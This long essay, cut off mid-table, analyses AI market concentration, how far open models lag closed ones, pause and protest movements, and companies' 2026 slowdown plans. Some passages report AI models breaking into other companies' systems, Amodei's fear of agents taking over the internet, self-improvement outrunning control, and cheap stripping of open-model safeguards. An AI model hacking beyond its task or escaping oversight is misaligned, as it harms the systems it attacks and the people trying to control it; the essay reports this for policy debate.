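According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, and OpenAI at a rate of over $40 billion. You and Bye cite estimates of $175 billion to nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market, so the two companies take more than half of it. The comparison between the two is less exact, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.

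Anthropic's rise also shows that the leader of a concentrated market can still change. Its annualized revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025, well below OpenAI's. But Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, and few other challengers have comparable backers.

Revenue does not measure the use of free models, which are mostly Chinese. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 new models from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, reports that five Chinese models rank among the most used each week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers choose between models more freely than most people do, so its rankings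 probably overstate the Chinese share of all use.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny companies scores close to zero. Five companies with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% score 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. Under US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight, so a merger of the two smallest companies in this example would add 300 points, while a merger of the two largest would add 1,500.

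Reliable shares exist only for the biggest companies in most AI markets, but their squares give a minimum score:

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Google 25%, four others 46% together | At least 1,150 |
| Compute used by the five developers above, counted as the whole market | 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10% | 2,220 |
| Compute used by the same five, as part of the world total | 11, 10, 7, 6 and 4% | At least 325 |
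| Generative AI revenue, mid-2026 | Anthropic 33–37%, OpenAI 20–23% | At least 1,450–1,900 |
| AI chip design, late 2026 | Nvidia about 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5% | At least 5,250 |

The world total in the third row is Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100 equivalents in operation. Chip design and manufacturing are highly concentrated by any reading, and revenue is close to the threshold for high concentration or above it. For compute, the answer depends on what counts as the market. Counting only the five leading developers guarantees a highly concentrated result, because five companies score at least 2,000 even if their shares are equal. Counting every chip in the world defines the market too broadly, because it includes computers that choose advertisements, which do not compete with those that train Claude.

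The index also doesn't measure political power. A company with 2% of the market could have more political power than one with 30%, if the smaller company supplies software that a country's police depend on and the larger one sells mostly to programmers who would switch within a day. A small share can also be dangerous. China's 5% of the world's AI compute equals about a million H100s, which Epoch AI says is enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

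### How far behind open models are

Jeremy Howard hoped that open-weight models would keep control of AI from being concentrated in a few hands. How well they do this depends partly on how soon they match the best closed models. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on the same test.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* brings together several such comparisons. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by a British government institute on hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, some with published questions and some with secret ones. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

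| What the test covers | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
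| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine tests with published questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag is longer on secret questions, probably because developers can prepare their models for published questions or accidentally train on them. An estimate of three or four months therefore seems too low, and four to ten months is more likely. These comparisons cover only closed models that companies have released or let outsiders test, so the lead may be larger for models still inside the companies.

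A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on the same index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

The effect of a halt on concentration depends largely on which developers it covers. If only the American companies with closed models stopped, open models could catch up within a year at their recent pace, which would spread power more widely, although their progress might slow once there were no better models to learn from. A worldwide halt that also covered open developers would preserve the gap between closed and open models.

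### American companies that use Chinese models

Some American companies have decided that a model a few months behind is good enough. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The committees had collected documents and briefings over seven months from three of them: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairs found that the models were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

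Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives some details from the report. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on computers in the United States, and an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Supporters of open models want this kind of independence from developers, since a company can keep using a downloaded model whatever its developer does next.

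Three companies are too few to show what share of American business uses these models, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anybody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for valuable work.

The House chairs see the same trend as a new kind of centralization under Beijing. They say Chinese developers lose a great deal of money, rely on state support and charge prices that American companies struggle to match. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Customers could keep the models they had, but would fall behind without new ones. The report's twelve recommendations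 include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The chairs also reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. That gap is close to Epoch AI's figure of six or seven months, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a lag of that length makes anyone safe. The chairs have a point, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars.

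### Training on scattered machines

Open models spread the use of AI, but somebody with a large cluster of chips still has to train them. Training across many ordinary sites would reduce the need for such a cluster, but chips normally exchange updates after every step, and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. One solution is for each site to train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

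In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. Training used about a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and roughly six operations per parameter per token, for a total of about 6 × 10^22 operations. That is around one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. For its next project, in 2025, the company further trained an existing Alibaba model, which needs less communication between sites than training a model from scratch.

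These projects show that the method works, but they were much too small to threaten the leading companies. They matter more for enforcing a halt. INTELLECT-1 would already have needed approval under MIRI's draft agreement, which requires approval above 10^22 operations. Inspectors would have had to find it in several countries at once.

### Whether rules concentrate markets

The best evidence on whether regulation itself favours large technology companies comes from privacy law. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. These vendors provide services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics, and many receive personal data about a site's visitors.

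One week after GDPR enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. A rise of that size would take a market from 1,600 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to about 1,870, which is above the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines.

The index can rise even when every vendor loses customers. Suppose one large vendor has contracts with 80 websites and four small vendors have contracts with 20 each. The large vendor has half of the 160 contracts, and the index is 3,125. If the large vendor then loses four contracts and each small vendor loses eight, the large vendor has 61% of the remaining 124, and the index rises to about 4,130.

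Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that handle personal data, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of 2018, the overall drop in vendor use and rise in concentration had disappeared. They lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. This suggests that a rule keeps concentrating a market only while people worry about it. The effect could therefore persist under an AI halt, because its supporters want strict enforcement.

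The study supports the common complaint that regulation helps big companies, but that complaint is usually about small companies struggling to pay for compliance. Here the websites were the customers, and they dropped small vendors more readily than large ones. Businesses that feared liability for their AI might similarly choose Google over a start-up. But the law was supposed to reduce the sharing of personal data, and for a while it did, so some concentration may have been a side effect of a real benefit. A halt on training also differs from this law because customers could keep all the suppliers they had.

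Most AI rules are too new for a study like this. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2025. American export controls on AI chips are older, and their effects on concentration seem mixed. China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen, although heavy spending by American companies would have reduced it anyway. Within China, tighter controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales, and Huawei overtook it as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

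## The protest and advocacy movements

No government has ordered a halt to frontier AI, so nobody can measure how a halt would affect the market. Most of the groups campaigning for one have had little money and drawn small crowds. PauseAI spent less in its first three years than Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure every ten minutes, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. But the campaign grew fast that year, and many of the newcomers worry at least as much about who controls AI as about what AI might do.

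### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", so the argument about who decides was there from the start. No company stopped training in response. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives.

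The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, consists of a short preamble and a one-sentence call for a prohibition. The preamble mentions fears ranging from economic uselessness and lost civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. They wanted the public's consent as well as time for experts to agree on safety rules, which had been the signatories' main demand in 2023.

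### PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat service Discord. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that by mid-2026 the organisation had groups in more than 15 countries, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and it had operated on less than $600,000 since its founding. They run PauseAI and wrote the post to raise money, so they had an incentive to present it favourably.

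PauseAI argues that policy experts have already convinced some politicians, who still do nothing because their voters never mention the subject. At a conference the group held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with it but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore tries to show politicians that voters are worried. One of its tools lets people email their representatives in under a minute, and twelve of its national groups ran a joint campaign that sent thousands of emails in fourteen countries. The German group has also briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament.

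Da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive, or about $3.5 million to expand everywhere they wanted to. The Future of Life Institute is far richer, partly because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. On the other side, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

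StopAI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and deliberately breaks the law in its protests. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. In September 2025 one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. That November an investigator for the public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco event and handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena to testify at the trial of StopAI protesters. The group hoped to use the trial to present the risk of extinction from AI to a jury.

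Later that month, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from someone once associated with StopAI. StopAI restated its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI's leaders believe that an association with violence is one of the few failures that could end a movement, and they promise to break publicly with anyone who advocates it. They use protests to show politicians how many people care, and they want those protests to look ordinary.

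ControlAI works mostly through legislators. Between late 2024 and May 2025 it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and by December 2025 over 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Backing a statement commits a politician to much less than voting for a law, but few of them had taken a public position on superintelligence before.

### Sanders's moratorium

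In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up" and ensure that the benefits reached more than the richest 1%. His argument was mainly about who holds power, and Buterin responded by proposing a "pause button" instead. In 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill. Leicht writes in *Press Play To Continue* that the bill would deal with other countries by restricting exports of AI chips. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy with their concerns, but moderate Democrats were calling the bill "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.

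Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. "It is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward", he said of the companies, as quoted on *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page by Irreplaceable, the American group that organized the October walkout. Sanders's initial concern was inequality, but he was now asking for much the same thing as people who had started out worried about extinction.

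### From extinction to who decides

Many of the campaigners who began with extinction still talk about it. In September 2026, an AI researcher's warning of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade made the news. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quoted Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, as saying that "if we don't pause, 10 per cent is somewhat optimistic". A month later, the organizers of the walkout wanted "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that day carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In London, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to oppose "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and let them join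 a climate, trade union, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ or student bloc.

The wider language suits organisations that have no position on superintelligence. A nurses' union, for example, may have no view on whether an AI system would try to kill people, but it has plenty of experience with employers who introduce machines without consulting staff. More than forty organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which calls "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI also endorsed it.

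The climate groups became involved mostly through the walkout. Its partners included the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, and Food & Water Watch, along with National Nurses United and the Women's March. Irreplaceable eventually listed 22 partners, but only three of them (Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable) also endorsed the declaration. None of the 22 is an obviously religious or conservative group. The churches and the climate campaigners have therefore supported similar causes mostly without working together.

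Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable only in August 2026, and they brought their own way of talking about power. They also use the older argument about extinction, so the movement has not simply replaced one message with another. Their walkout page quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Further down, they refuse to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

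PauseAI's own marchers have changed much less. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The danger of human extinction"), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, quotes three people at the November march in London, all of whom feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Some activists make both arguments together. In September a member of Pull The Plug interrupted an AI event in London to say that people feared both a 10% chance of AI destroying everyone and data centres causing drought, according to Anadolu's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

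Fear of extinction can also recruit large numbers of people by itself. Foot reported that tens of thousands had signed up to PauseAI UK within days of Jacob Coxon's warnings about AI and the news of AI agents hacking companies. "Suddenly the message clicks", Miller said. Unions and churches, by contrast, offer members who already know each other. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went, rather than dropping out, were mainly the ones with friends in the campaign and experience of organizing.

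### How many people turn out

| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind | 2 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and other groups, London | About 300 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout to "freeze AI", outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | From hundreds to about 1,000 |
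| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that the September protest took place outside a large technology conference. It came five days after Amodei called for pacing, when the news was widely covering AI danger. PauseAI also demonstrated in Berlin that week. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), an article about why worry over AI leads so few people to protest, describes the Berlin rally as one of the first of its kind in Germany.

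The walkout was ambitious for an organisation two months old. Students in Boston planned to leave their classes to demand a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), and KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. If all 50 rallies had been as small as the one outside OpenAI, about 1,200 people would have taken part. Some campus rallies were probably larger, but the small turnout in San Francisco is hard to dismiss because no city has more people with direct knowledge of the industry.

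Reports differ on the size of the November march in London. Anadolu put the crowd at hundreds, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported nearly a thousand, most of them young. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also reports around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called it its largest rally so far. Even 1,000 marchers would be at most one in twenty of the "tens of thousands" who had signed up in September. A drop is unsurprising because signing up takes a minute and marching takes most of a Saturday, but it makes the sign-ups a poor guide to how many people PauseAI can call on.

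Two weeks later, Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along a similar route, from the BBC to Downing Street, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Thirty-five of the marchers had come by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a data centre (Royle, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). One of them, Paul, complained that nobody had properly consulted the town and that the centre "won't be used for us". Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, worried about water after a long drought.

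### What crowds of this size can achieve

Politicians pay attention to protests under some conditions. In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientists Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians news reports of a demonstration and varied the details. The size of the crowd and whether the protesters agreed with each other most influenced what the politicians thought and planned to do. This is a problem for the AI campaigns, because the easiest way to draw a bigger crowd is to admit more causes, which also makes the protesters more likely to disagree.

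Protests can also affect elections. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held its first big rallies on a single day in April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, so the researchers could compare wet towns with similar dry ones. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote the following year. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, and Tea Party supporters had a major party to vote for. Supporters of an AI halt are scattered across both parties, so it is harder for either to win their votes as a group.

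The organizers of the October walkout model it on the rally of 12 June 1982, when about a million people gathered in Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they write, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate voted one down, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, and some historians give the protesters part of the credit. Even if those historians are right, the agreement took five years and a crowd a thousand times as large as PauseAI's biggest.

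### What the groups demand

| Group | Demand | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| **StopAI** | A permanent ban on superintelligence | The technology |
| **ControlAI** | A ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful AI | The technology |
| **PauseAI** | A treaty that pauses frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Both, the technology first |
| **Future of Life Institute** | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it | Both |
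| **Bernie Sanders** | A data-centre moratorium, then also a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Both, power first |
| **Irreplaceable** | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules | Both, power first |
| **Pull The Plug** | Regulation and democratic oversight | Centralization |
| **Devon data-centre campaigners** | No data centre near Great Torrington | Local harm, and who benefits |

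These placements are based on what each group asks for, and individual supporters' views vary a good deal. On 5 December, some people on Pull The Plug's march carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", though the group itself asks for regulation and has adopted the slogan in its *Let People Control AI*.

The groups' slogans are more compatible than their demands. If XLinks moved its project from Devon to Norway, the people on the coach would get what they wanted, but PauseAI would gain nothing. Congress could satisfy much of Irreplaceable's coalition by passing strong laws on jobs, surveillance and water, then let frontier training resume without the proof of safety that PauseAI demands. A ban on superintelligence alone would satisfy ControlAI but leave in place today's companies and data centres, which are most of what Pull The Plug objects to.

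Protesters who fear concentrated power mostly want AI to slow down or come under stricter rules. None of the groups in this section shares Andreessen and Verdon's view that faster development is the cure for centralization.

### Whether the coalition will break up

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks a pause is bad policy even if the only goal is to prevent catastrophe. He considers it lucky that several private companies now compete at the frontier and that democracies control most of the supply chain. He would add transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside audits, then fix whatever problems the auditors found.

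His political argument starts with the pause's supporters. Sanders on the left and Hawley on the right can agree that AI companies need restraining, but he doubts that such a coalition can reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, writing that "clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators". Moderates may condemn the pause because doing so easily makes them look sensible. Pause campaigners would then lose the usual benefit of taking a radical position, which is making milder proposals seem reasonable.

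Experiments on this effect partly support him. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people thought better of a moderate group when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. StopAI's blockades could therefore make PauseAI more acceptable, but there is less reason to expect Sanders's bill to help anyone more moderate, because it makes a radical demand through the ordinary legislative process.

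Leicht is even more worried about what would happen if the coalition won. People who fear extinction have smaller organisations than people who fear for their jobs or the environment, so they would lose when the two groups bargained. "You'll get a pause, but perhaps not the export ban", he writes. Politicians who wanted a victory before an election would pass the American measures and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and AI development would restart in countries where American campaigners had no influence.

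Some of this already looks too pessimistic. By September Sanders had moved from data centres to superintelligence itself, so the coalition's other concerns had not displaced the fear of catastrophe. But the idea "going mainstream" among House Democrats in July was the data-centre moratorium, which is close to the poor substitute Leicht describes.

There are small signs of division among the campaigners too. PauseAI organized its February march with groups that focus on present harms, and da Rui and Fournes say people who came because of those harms ended up supporting a pause. In the autumn, PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched separately. PauseAI's leaders avoid general anti-AI sentiment, but they use worries about work to start conversations about extinction, in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's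 post, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

Commenters also disagreed about PauseAI US, a separate organisation whose director, Holly Elmore, publicly condemns people for working at AI companies. One critic called her attacks personal and unwarranted, and argued that the shared name links the two groups regardless of their legal status. A member of her staff defended the view that such work is morally wrong.

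### Whether someone else will take it over

A coalition that held together could still end up serving someone else's interests. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post relayed an argument from a group chat that campaigners who gather public support but lack political skill will lose control of that support to more skilled people. According to the argument, AI companies might form a sham consortium to regulate themselves, win a say over which research to permit, and then block everyone's work except their own. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, though historians still dispute whether the railways captured it.

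A second commenter replied that the argument would count against any regulation, and that even captured regulation would leave fewer companies racing than no regulation would. The person who had passed on the argument agreed that it was a weak reason to stop campaigning, though someone in the chat had preferred quiet diplomacy, which outsiders would find harder to take over. The second commenter's reply works for people who mainly fear the race, but a consortium that outlaws its competitors is already the outcome that opponents of centralization fear, and for them no halt might well be better.

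PauseAI's leaders accept that co-optation is a real threat and have tried to design the organisation to resist it. The group makes one demand, an international treaty, so that supporters can tell when someone offers them something else. Its chapters sign a charter and use the name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw. It avoids siding with any party and wants its members to expect clever attempts to win them over. A director of the Australian group gave an example of this vigilance. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for the equivalent of greenwashing.

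These precautions should help against drift inside PauseAI, but they do much less about its allies. PauseAI can stop a chapter from using its name, but it has no similar control over a senator or a teachers' union, and these allies would have far more influence over any law that Congress passed.

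## The AI companies' calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies started asking for a slowdown in the second half of 2026, which made it harder to dismiss PauseAI's fear that they might take over the campaign for one. Most people who fear the technology thought the companies were asking for far too little, and people who fear concentrated power suspected them of trying to write rules that would protect their own lead.

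### From a statement to a two-week pause

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. It says that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results. It also says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

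In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Critics responded within days. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, they accused the companies of regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. The usual answer to the last complaint is that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that AI might soon need to slow down, but that no single company could risk going first.

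Three weeks later OpenAI did slow down alone, though not for long. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company gave two reasons for concern. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

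By 11 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Altman was telling staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra. A company this short of chips gives up less by pausing, because it can switch some of its chips from training to serving paying customers.

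### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, so Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk by spending an extra year or two on alignment.

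Two developments persuaded him that companies had to slow down:

- **AI was helping to build better AI.** He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
- **OpenAI's models had attacked other companies.** The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not treat this as one company's failure.

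His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

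Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised the same within hours. Amodei's step on coordination between companies was harder because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products, so he wanted the US government to grant a waiver. That same day, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public.

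### The White House accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord covers much more than the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Its commitments are voluntary. According to Amodei, the accord recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

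In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. These measures might make the companies more careful, but none limits how fast a company can train new models. An auditor hired by the company is also a weaker check than a government inspector.

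### The two plans of 30 November

Amodei's second essay outlines a law based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
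3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

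The speed limit is the most original of these proposals. AI already helps companies with routine jobs, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human involvement, and the successor might do the same. Amodei wants companies to stop well short of that. During the wait, researchers could study the new model while continuing their other work with the previous one. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

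Anthropic also independently decided to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for research on later ones. It postponed pre-training its next model from November until January at the earliest. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the Chinese business report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026), Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and would postpone the training again if it had not met its safety standards by January.

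Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that society still needs limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each new threshold.

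They also argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to remove the limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

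They were much vaguer about how to measure or enforce the limits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the plan gave government no role and suggested defining thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

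OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what a model gains from reasoning at length before answering. The figures OpenAI published also came from its private computer code, so outsiders could not check them. A regulator would need a better measure, since a company's models could become far more capable without their perplexity falling enough to reach a threshold.

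### How much time the plans would buy

Eli Lifland estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay some milestones. Dewi Gould and J Bostock did so separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
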